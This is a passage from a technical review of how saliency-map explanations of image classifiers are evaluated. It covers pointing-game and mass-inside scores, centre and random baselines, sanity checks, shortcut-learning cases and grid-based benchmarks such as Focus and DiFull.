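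The problem also affects video. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested saliency methods for a video classifier on 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects in nearly every frame. A random point fell inside a box in 44% of frames, and the centre point did in 70%. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 66%, and integrated gradients scored 70%. Neither beat the centre point, so they look useful only when compared with random pointing. Their own method reached 81%, and an LRP variant designed for this type of network reached 90%.

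The random control in this study put 49% of its mass inside the boxes. By the derivation above, its two scores should have been nearly equal, but they differ by five points, which is too large a gap for independent random peaks over more than 4,600 frames. The gap could arise if the control reused one random map for every clip, because there would then be only 16 peak positions, one per frame. A random baseline needs a new random map for each clip, or the formula can replace it.

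*Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (Gu and Tresp, 2020) also reports that pointing at the centre did surprisingly well, and introduces its own version of the extended pointing game in response. In this version, the part of a map that holds a chosen percentage of its energy must lie in the object's box. This penalises maps with scattered relevance, but it doesn't remove the advantage of the centre. A map with all its relevance on a few central pixels keeps the same pixels at every percentage and scores exactly what the centre point scores.

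### A benchmark at the ceiling

When the chance level is high, good and mediocre methods score close together near the top of the scale. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues document this in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a preprint from August 2026. They ran 13 saliency methods on eight networks and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact masks. The networks were ResNet-50, a conventional convolutional network, and seven designs from the vision transformer family, most of which split the image into patches that exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Two of the methods need a form of attention that only one of the networks has, so most comparisons involve eleven methods. Every map explained the network's predicted category, and the results come from a single random seed.

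For the pointing game, Nishankar and colleagues drew one tight box around each mask. These boxes filled 59% of the picture on average, so a random point should score 0.59, and in their test it scored 0.61. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the other networks.

They then computed mass inside the exact masks for six of the methods. The masks covered 18% of the image on average, and no method put more than 60% of its mass inside them. The table shows both scores for Grad-CAM and for VarGrad, which adds noise to the image many times and uses the variance of the resulting gradients as the map.

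| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing (box) | Grad-CAM, mass inside (mask) | VarGrad, pointing (box) | VarGrad, mass inside (mask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
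| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of scoring against bounding boxes. On the mask score, VarGrad ties with or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. A Grad-CAM map on Swin-B has only 7 × 7 cells, so its peak can easily land in a large central box while much of the map's relevance lies outside the object.

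But the drop from 1.00 to 0.51 on Swin-B reflects more than the effect of the boxes. The benchmark replaced the box with a mask and also scored the whole mass instead of the peak. It did not report how often the peak landed inside the mask, so the two effects cannot be separated. The chance level also fell. A score of 1.00 is 1.7 times its chance level, while 0.51 is 2.8 times its own, so the lower score is arguably more impressive.

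The chance level of 0.18 may be too low. One box surrounds the whole mask, so two birds at opposite ends of a picture share a box that spans it, which might explain part of the gap between 59% and 18%. However, Myana and colleagues also used ImageNet-S, and their results suggest larger objects. IDGI's IoU was at most 0.03, so it presumably selected very few pixels, and its pixel accuracy, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, should be close to the background's share. That would put the objects at 30% to 40% of the picture. This is only a rough check, because the two studies drew different subsets and may have cropped the images differently. If the true share in the benchmark were 35%, plain gradients would be below chance on four of the eight networks, where they put 28% to 32% of their mass inside the object.

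Grad-CAM's failure on the two EfficientViT networks is harder to attribute to the scoring, because it appears in both scores. On EfficientViT-B2, its pointing accuracy of 0.55 is below that of a random point. With 1,000 images the standard error is about 0.016, so the shortfall is probably real. To score below chance, a method has to select places where objects tend not to be, and in the published examples the relevance moved to the corners and the background. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the networks' "linear" attention, which needs less computation and lets every position draw on the whole image. In 20 images, they found that the strength of the final features varied about half as much across the picture as in Swin-B. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the networks also differ in size and other respects.

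A method's good score on one network is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing accuracy on each network. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). Identical rankings would give 1, and shuffled rankings gave 0.00. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

Some of this disagreement could be noise caused by scores being near the ceiling. On ResNet-50 the top four methods are within 0.01 of each other, or about ten images, and rankings based on such small gaps would not repeat well even on the same network. We can check this with the published mask scores, none of which is near the ceiling. Ranking the six methods by mask score gives an average correlation of about 0.4 over all eight networks, much the same as before. Without the two EfficientViTs, on which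 Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ fail, it rises to about 0.8. Most of the disagreement in mask score rankings therefore comes from those two networks, and the rankings are fairly similar across the other six.

Eight networks are also too few to separate methods with similar ranks. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked best on pointing accuracy, but in the benchmark's significance test it was significantly better than only two other methods, plain gradients and gradient × input.

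### Making the test harder

The simplest remedy is to keep only images with small objects. This lowers the chance level, but it has less effect on the score from always choosing the centre. On VOC's "difficult" subset, where objects cover less than a quarter of the image, a random point would hit less than 25% of the time without the margin, but the centre still scored 42.6%.

Requiring several categories in each image is more effective because it exposes maps that ignore the category they are supposed to explain. Such a map has the same maximum for "dog" as for "bicycle". If the annotations are masks that do not overlap, that point can be right for at most one category. Zhang and colleagues needed about 116,000 maps for COCO's 40,137 validation images, or nearly three categories per image. Leaving the margin aside, a method that ignores the category could hit on at most 35% of the maps.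 Their best method scored 53.8%, a wide gap, although the comparison is not exact because that score is averaged over categories instead of maps. The argument is weaker for boxes because they often overlap, and a point inside the boxes for both "person" and "horse" counts for both. Joining several images into a grid prevents this overlap.

Masks are worth the extra effort for this reason and because their chance level is lower. They do not remove the advantage of the centre, though, and these studies do not show how large that advantage is for mass inside. Nishankar and colleagues tested no centre map, and Trędowicz and colleagues reported the centre's pointing accuracy but not its mass inside. A smooth blob in the middle of the picture would be an easy control to add.

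Whatever the images, a paper can report how far a method improves on the centre. If the centre scores $c$ and the method scores $s$, the normalised gain is

$$\text{Gain}=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

This is the number of hits the method adds where the centre misses, minus the number it loses where the centre hits, divided by the number of centre misses. It is 0 for a method that does as well as the centre and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows the scores that Zhang and colleagues published for the network GoogLeNet, with the gain in brackets.

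| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| LRP | 72.8% (0.11) | 50.2% (0.13) | 40.2% (0.17) | 32.7% (0.17) |
| Gradients | 79.3% (0.32) | 61.4% (0.33) | 42.6% (0.21) | 36.3% (0.21) |
| CAM | 80.8% (0.37) | 61.9% (0.34) | 41.6% (0.19) | 35.0% (0.19) |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1% (0.51) | 72.3% (0.52) | 53.8% (0.36) | 48.3% (0.36) |

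Every method's accuracy falls on the difficult subsets, but its gain hardly changes. On VOC, the contrastive method recovers about half of the centre point's misses on both the full set and the difficult subset. For these methods, the "difficult" images seem to be difficult mainly for the centre point. LRP's raw scores are also much higher on VOC than on COCO, although its improvement over the centre point is larger on COCO.

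The gain is less suitable for judging a single map. When a classifier relies on an object in the middle of the picture, a faithful map should point there, but this adds nothing to the gain. Reporting accuracy separately for the images where the centre point misses the object avoids penalising the method for agreeing with the centre point, but it leaves fewer images to test on. On VOC, about three in ten would remain.

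## Whether pointing at the object shows that an explanation is right

A map that beats the centre of the picture contains some information about where the object is. Whether it also explains the classifier correctly is a separate matter, and getting from one to the other takes an argument:

1. The classifier bases its decision on the object.
2. A correct map puts relevance where the classifier found its evidence.
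3. Therefore, of two maps for the same picture, the one that overlaps more with the object is the more correct.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) state in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that localisation tests assume an annotated region, such as the object's mask, is the true explanation. The argument can fail at each of its three steps.

### A classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

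Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that condenses the fine texture of the whole image into one long list of numbers and feeds it to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at finding pictures of horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But in their LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner.

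The map could have been wrong, so the important evidence comes from changing the pictures. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. Cutting it out significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

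For a tagged picture, a faithful map of the Fisher vector classifier therefore misses the horse, so it fails the pointing game and has almost no relevance inside the bounding box. A map with all its relevance on the horse would score perfectly on both measures but hide the classifier's fault. This case is not unique. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, mentions it alongside a classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them.

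The 2016 paper also compared the relevance inside and outside the bounding box, but did so to study the classifiers. Its measure is the average relevance per pixel outside the box divided by the average inside:

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|\bar G|}\sum_{i\in\bar G}R_i}{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}R_i}$$

The ratio $\mu$ can be converted into the share of the mass inside the box, which is $a/(a+\mu(1-a))$ if the box fills a fraction $a$ of the picture. For boats, $\mu$ was 1.08 with the Fisher vector classifier and 0.28 with the network. If the box fills a quarter of the picture, the corresponding shares are 0.24 and 0.54.

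Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, not that LRP worked badly on that classifier. Before comparing the maps with the boxes, they had scrambled image regions in the order of their LRP scores and found that the output fell faster than with random orders. That gave them some grounds to trust the maps, so they could use the ratio to learn about the classifier. Anyone who wants to use the ratio to grade the maps needs to know already what the classifier relies on.

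Averages over a category can also hide a fault. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio for horses was 0.40, lower than for seven of the other 19 categories, presumably because most horse pictures had no tag. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped a fine-tuned neural network's maps by similarity and found that it also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding at the borders of the image, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. They had missed this when they inspected the maps for all 20 categories by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. In the 2016 measurements, the neural network's ratio was lowest for aeroplanes, at 0.09, although the two papers may not have used the same trained network.

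### Which part of the object

A classifier that relies on the object alone may still need only part of it, and different classifiers may need different parts. In the 2016 comparison, the Fisher vector classifier responded to the woolly texture of sheep, while the network responded to their outline. For ships, the best evidence was the wheelhouse in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others.

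Unlike intersection over union, the pointing game and mass inside don't penalise a map for marking only the relevant part of the object, but they also don't penalise it for marking the wrong part. A map with all its relevance on the wool has a mass inside of 1 for both classifiers, and so does a map with all its relevance on the outline, although each map is wrong for one of the classifiers.

It may not even be possible to name the right part. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) gradually replace a picture with a neutral one, such as a blurred copy, and search for the order of replacement that preserves the classification longest and the order that destroys it fastest. The parts replaced last in the first search are often not those replaced first in the second, though one would expect them to match. In some pictures, any of several parts is enough to preserve the category,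 so nothing determines which should be replaced last. In others, the classification is so fragile that nothing determines which should be replaced first. If a horse's head and its legs are each sufficient, a map of either is defensible, whereas the second premise requires the evidence to have one location.

### Maps that ignore the model

A map can also highlight the object without using the classifier. Objects tend to have sharp edges and more texture than the sky or lawn behind them, so a method that detects these features in the image will find many objects.

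In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) mentioned localisation, continuity and selectivity as existing ways to assess a map, but devised two tests of their own to check whether the map depends on what the model has learned. In the parameter randomisation test, they replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random values in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed much the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

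For the data randomisation test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, so the map would have looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

To explain such results, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. The pattern of active units, and therefore the gradient, is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced pictures strikingly similar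 to some of the saliency maps.

Localisation scores can favour a method that fails both tests. Guided backpropagation fails them and Grad-CAM passes, yet in Raatikainen and Rahtu's comparison on COCO, guided backpropagation had more of its mass on the object than Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.

The randomisation tests have turned out to be less decisive than they first appeared. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did badly on them but clearly outperformed gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured the effect on the output. They give two reasons for the discrepancy. One lies in the similarity measure, SSIM, which compares small patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in two maps. It contains the factor

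$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical patches and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Fresh random noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so a method that outputs noise gets a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them to pass.

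The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map must therefore give the grass little relevance both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should look partly alike. In ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry signals around a layer, the class scores remained correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomised a layer, so a method that produced a completely different map would have been unfaithful.

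Some failures also depend on how researchers set up the test. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, integrated gradients maps of a randomised network resembled the originals when the researchers took absolute values, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation between the maps dropped to zero almost immediately. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue from experiments on simple custom tasks that some of the original conclusions may reflect the choice of task more than the methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes from this that failing the test does not prove a method is insensitive to the weights in general.

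Researchers still run these tests but make more modest claims. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a VGG-16 network and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), maps from a trained and a fully randomised network had an IoU of 0.042 on 100 ImageNet images. This figure is hard to interpret without the size of the masks, because two unrelated random masks that each cover 8% of a picture also have an IoU of about 0.04. The Pearson correlation between the maps was 0.278, which suggests that some of their structure came from the image or the network's design.

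*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a more specific problem with LIME and KernelSHAP, which score superpixels (small patches of similar neighbouring pixels) instead of single pixels. After VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 were fully randomised, the maps ranked the pixels quite differently, but their edge patterns still had a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals. Both methods compute the superpixel outlines from the image alone, before the classifier has any influence. When a high-scoring superpixel lies on the object, its fit to the object's edge therefore gives no information about the classifier.

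### Whether the classifier's faults cancel out

A defender of localisation scores can reply that comparing methods doesn't require a perfect classifier, because all the methods explain the same network on the same pictures. If the network relies partly on context, every method scores lower and the ranking stays the same.

Suppose that 40% of a classifier's evidence for "boat" is in the water and 60% is in the boat. A faithful map then has a mass inside of 0.60. A map that puts all the evidence on the boat has a mass inside of 1.00, so the less faithful map scores higher.

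But maps can also go wrong in the other direction. Let $e$ be the share of the evidence on the object and $a$ the share of the picture that the object fills. If a method spreads a fraction $s$ of its relevance evenly over the whole picture and places the rest faithfully, its mass inside is

$$m=(1-s)\,e+s\,a$$

If it instead moves a fraction $b$ of its relevance onto the object regardless of the classifier, its mass inside is

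$$m=(1-b)\,e+b$$

The table uses $e = 0.60$ and $a = 0.25$.

| Map | Mass inside | Distance from the faithful value |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the relevance scattered evenly | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Faithful | 0.60 | 0 |
| Half of the relevance moved onto the object | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| All of the relevance on the object | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The reply is correct if the methods differ only in how much relevance they scatter. A method that scatters less then scores higher whenever the evidence is denser on the object than elsewhere, even if the classifier uses a good deal of context. But the reply fails if some methods put extra relevance on objects regardless of where the evidence is, because this bias raises the score while making the map worse. Edge-like maps and superpixels could plausibly cause such a bias, as could a tendency to put relevance in the centre. Without knowing $e$, nobody can tell from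 the scores alone whether two methods differ in scatter or in this bias.

Localisation can still serve as a rough comparison if independent experiments support the claim that the classifier relies on the object. Researchers might replace the background and check that the output stays about the same, then replace the object and check that the output drops. If the experiments suggest that at least 90% of the evidence is on the object, a map with a mass inside of 0.30 must have put at least 60% of its relevance in the wrong place. But two maps that score 0.92 and 0.97 are both compatible with the experiments, so the difference is no reason to prefer the second.

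The 90% is approximate because, when the object and its background work together, how much credit each gets depends on the rule for dividing it, as it did for the minimum of two numbers. Constructed images allow a more reliable test because their designer controls where the evidence is.

### Brain scans and chest X-rays

The reply about a shared classifier does not apply when a study uses one saliency method on two different networks, as Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) did in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour, which radiologists had outlined on the slices. They trained a ResNet-50 network to classify the tumours by type, once in the ordinary way and once with an added term in the training objective.

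The added term rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps. If someone flips or crops a scan, the map should flip or shift with it, and it should resemble the original scan's map more than it resembles the maps of other scans. Training never uses the tumour outlines. The table gives averages over five splits of the patients into training and test groups.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency term | Better if |
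|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Mass inside | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

The metrics in the last three rows measure faithfulness by restoring or removing the parts of the scan that the map ranks highest. Both localisation scores rose, but only insertion improved among these three, while deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. The three metrics also gave conflicting results within single tumour types. For meningioma, insertion got worse (0.96 to 0.90) while region removal improved (0.44 to 0.53), and for glioma, insertion improved while region removal got worse.

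Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap with the tumour is not evidence of a general gain in faithfulness. Their data support this, but not the stronger claim that faithfulness fell. The deletion score changed by 0.05, less than its standard deviation of 0.07 over the five divisions for each network. The study used one network design, one saliency method and one random seed. Insertion and deletion scores also depend on how each network reacts to damaged scans, so they can differ between networks even if the maps are equally faithful.

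The higher localisation scores have at least two possible explanations. The second network may rely more on the tumour, or the training, which directly targets the Grad-CAM maps, may have changed those maps with little effect on what the network relies on.

The dataset makes the first premise especially doubtful. Wallis and Buvat, whom Akter and colleagues cite, showed that a classifier can predict the type of tumour in these scans from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy and which slice the dataset's makers selected. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, but their pointing game scores were below 13% and their mass inside scores were below 6%. The networks may have recognised the part of the head in the slice, or Grad-CAM's grid, only 12 × 12 cells at this image size, may have been too coarse for small tumours. The scores are consistent with both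 explanations, and without a chance level for each tumour type it is hard to judge how low they are.

Medical imaging studies had already found poor overlap. Akter and colleagues cite Arun and colleagues (2021), who assessed how well saliency maps locate abnormalities, and Saporta and colleagues (2022), who compared saliency methods on chest X-rays. Akter and colleagues summarise these studies as finding that methods varied substantially and had limited agreement with the annotated disease. Whatever the cause, such maps fail a doctor who wants them to find the disease. But poor agreement doesn't by itself show that a map is unfaithful, because a faithful map of a classifier that relies on something other than the disease would also agree poorly with the annotations.

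### When the evidence has no outline

Some classifiers have no compact object for a saliency map to point at. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector of AI-generated photographs for a marketplace where customers attach pictures to reviews. The evidence that a picture is synthetic is a statistical pattern spread over the whole frame. If a generator made the entire picture, the correct region is the whole frame, so the fraction of any map's mass inside that region is 1.

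An early version of their detector had an almost perfect area under the precision–recall curve, 0.9999. This fell to 0.7254 when they saved the synthetic test images in the same file format as the real ones. Most of the detector's apparent performance had come from traces of file compression, which no bounding box could have captured.

Kuturin and colleagues used 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had altered one area. They computed 17 maps for an improved detector, including a blob in the centre and an edge map, neither of which uses the detector. They measured each map's overlap with a mask of the area that the tool was told to change. For comparison with the overlap scores, they also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how much further the detector's output fell than with a random map.

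| Map | Pointing game | Average precision | Extra fall in output (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge map | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) |
| Centre blob | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.205 | 0.183 | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) |

The edge map scored higher in the pointing game than every method that gave a usable map for all 200 pictures. Random masking scored 0.800, but only five of its maps contained any positive relevance. In the blurring test, neither the edge map nor the centre blob was distinguishable from a random map. Integrated gradients did well in that test, although its average precision was barely above the random map's 0.170. Someone choosing by overlap with the object would have picked the edge map over integrated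 gradients and learned nothing about the detector.

The masks are an imperfect standard because, for one of the three editing tools, typically about a third of the area that changed lay outside the mask. A faithful map could therefore score lower for highlighting that area. The detector also recognised only 75 of the 200 edited pictures as synthetic. The result of the blurring test depends on how regions are removed. On an earlier detector, the superpixel methods that Kuturin and colleagues had developed had an advantage when regions were blurred but a disadvantage when they were replaced with an average colour.

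## Localisation tests in which the relevant region is known

Researchers who compute a localisation score on ordinary photographs assume that the classifier relied on the annotated object. They can instead build images so that the evidence lies in a known region. They have done this by tiling photographs of different categories into a grid, asking questions about computer-generated scenes, and painting shapes onto backgrounds unrelated to the category.

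### Grids of photographs

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced the grid pointing game in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*. They arranged nine small photographs, each from a different category, in a 3 × 3 grid, gave the whole grid to the classifier and computed a map for each category. The score is mass inside, here the share of the map's positive relevance that falls in the category's own cell. A uniform map therefore scores $1/n^2$ on an $n \times n$ grid, which is 0.11 for nine cells and 0.25 for four.

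Since the region is a whole photograph, nobody has to outline objects. It also does not matter whether the classifier recognises boats by the hull or by the water, because both are in the boat's cell. The design removes the advantage that central blobs and edge detectors have on single photographs. A method that ignores the category produces the same map for every cell's category, so the scores of the cells add up to 1 and their average is exactly $1/n^2$, whatever the map looks like.

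A grid only works if the classifier can recognise each photograph on its own, so Böhle and colleagues used the photographs it classified most confidently. They also designed a new type of network whose computation yields a saliency map. On that network, these maps localised better than those from every other method they tried.

In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) tested existing networks more widely, comparing up to six methods on three networks and four datasets. Their mosaics have four cells in random order, two showing the target category and two showing other categories. The score, called Focus, is the share of positive relevance in the two target cells, so the chance level is 0.5. The table gives a selection of the mean scores.

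| Method | Dogs vs. Cats, ResNet-18 | Indoor scenes, VGG16 | ImageNet, AlexNet | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.97 | – | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
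| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SmoothGrad did not exceed 0.58 in any of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, but it had the best average rank in the pointing game on the photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used. The two studies used different networks and may have handled the signs of the gradients differently, but the reversal makes sense because most of those photographs have one main object, which a method can find without regard to the category. A method that ignores the category scores at chance on a mosaic.

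Random masking also does worse on grids. It beat plain gradients by ten percentage points in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, but Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found that it performed poorly on 2 × 2 grids. This may be because it leaves low positive relevance nearly everywhere, which may also explain its poor score for mass inside on photographs.

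As a check, Arias-Duart and colleagues replaced the weights of a VGG16 network with random values, and Grad-CAM's mean score for "cat" fell from 0.94 to 0.49. They also found higher scores when the mosaic's two target cells were next to each other, especially in the top row. Some relevance probably spills over the borders between cells, and this lowers the score less when the neighbouring cell is also a target.

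### Evidence in the wrong cell

A faithful map can still score low on a grid. In one of Arias-Duart and colleagues' mosaics, the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" put much of its relevance on the head of an iguana and scored 0.49. The iguana has a round patch on its jowl that resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. In a mosaic where the patch was hardly visible, the score was 0.82. The network probably used the patch as evidence for "peacock", and a faithful map should show that.

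In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) tested how similarity between classes affects localisation scores. They used mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, which share few features, and mosaics of two mountain dog breeds that most people would confuse. Scores were much lower for the dogs. A tester who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the methods got worse or the classifier drew on both breeds.

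They also extended the Focus score to negative relevance, which ought to lie in the cells of the other categories. If $tn$ is the amount of negative relevance in those cells and $fp$ the amount of positive relevance there, then

$$\text{Specificity}=\frac{tn}{tn+fp}$$

A map can score high on Focus and low on specificity. For example, a map with 9 units of positive relevance in the target cells, 1 unit elsewhere and no negative relevance has a Focus score of 0.90 and a specificity of 0. B-cos networks, another design whose computation yields its own maps, did well on Focus but had a specificity close to zero because they produced hardly any negative relevance. On ImageNet with ResNet50, no method averaged more than 0.6 on specificity.

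To test whether the choice of photographs affects the ranking of methods, Fresz and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each mosaic. They measured agreement between the rankings with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for random rankings. For the Focus score on ResNet50, $\alpha$ was 0.88 with cats and cars and 0.71 with all of ImageNet. For the smaller network VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. A user with a ResNet50 can therefore expect the ranking to hold for most new mosaics, but it may still change with a different score.

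### Cutting off the other cells

To rule out cases like the iguana's, Rao and colleagues changed the network so that it could not use the other cells. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately, and the final part of the network, which turns features into category scores, runs on each photograph's features alone. The score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on any pixel outside its cell, so relevance assigned elsewhere is wrong under any interpretation.

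The tests used 2 × 2 grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and 2,000 maps per method. The bottom-right cell held a second photograph of the top-left category. A method that highlights everything resembling the category will mark both cells, even though only one can affect the output.

Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grids but worse on DiFull, where it often marked both cells. The reason is that it averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose one feature has activations of 8, 1, 1 and 8 in the four cells, and only the first cell affects the output, with a gradient of 1. The average gradient is 0.25, and Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by it:

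$$0.25\times(8,1,1,8)=(2,\;0.25,\;0.25,\;2)$$

Only 2 of the 4.5 units lie in the correct cell, so the score is 0.44. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position instead gives $(8, 0, 0, 0)$ and a score of 1.

Methods based on the gradient at each pixel scored almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradient is exactly zero for a pixel that cannot affect the output. When Rao and colleagues applied the same methods to the input image on the ordinary grids, the methods put nearly as much positive relevance outside the correct cell as inside it. Even a network with random weights would have zero gradients in the cells that are cut off, so its gradient maps would pass DiFull although the network has learned nothing. In their 2023 extension, Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse check that a good method must pass, and note that it cannot assess where the relevance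 lies within the correct cell.

Occlusion also did well, since covering a cell that is cut off does not change the output. Random masking did not do well because it credits a pixel with the output whenever the pixel is visible, even when the output is high only because the mask also left the correct cell visible.

### How much of the network a method explains

Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while gradient × input and integrated gradients explain the whole network, back to the input pixels. Rao and colleagues considered this comparison unfair and applied every method at the same layers. At the last layer, gradient × input and integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM on ordinary grids, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to come from having less of the network to explain.

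They also blurred the pixel maps. With a wide blur on VGG11, integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. To see how this can happen, suppose that half of the pixels in the target cell have a relevance of 11 and the other half −9, while half of those in another cell have 9 and the other half −11. The target cell has 11/20 of the positive relevance, so the score is 0.55. If a blur averages neighbouring pixels, the target cell becomes +1 everywhere and the other cell −1, and the score rises to 1. The original map already contained this difference in average relevance, but it is lost when the score drops negative values before summing.

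The blur did not help gradient × input on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which recentres the signals between layers and so scrambles their signs. When they tested VGG11 with batch normalisation, the blur no longer brought a systematic improvement.

LRP did best in the 2023 extension, localising well at every layer. But the result depended on a setting, $\gamma$, that controls how much extra weight the method gives to positive contributions as it passes relevance back towards the input. At the input, LRP localised poorly with values up to 0.01 and well with larger ones. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches the deep Taylor rule, which ignores negative contributions. Rao and colleagues explain that relevance then keeps the sign it had near the output, so the map at the input keeps the good localisation of the last layers. The high score comes partly from leaving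 out some of what the network computes. Rao and colleagues also show that rewriting a network without changing its outputs can make LRP give high relevance to pixels with no influence.

### Questions about rendered scenes

A grid can show whether a map highlights the right photograph, but its cells are large. CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, has smaller targets. It consists of 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each with three to ten simple objects of varying shape, size, colour and material on a plain grey surface. The network gets a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and selects one of 28 answers. The software that generates each picture also records which pixels belong to which object.

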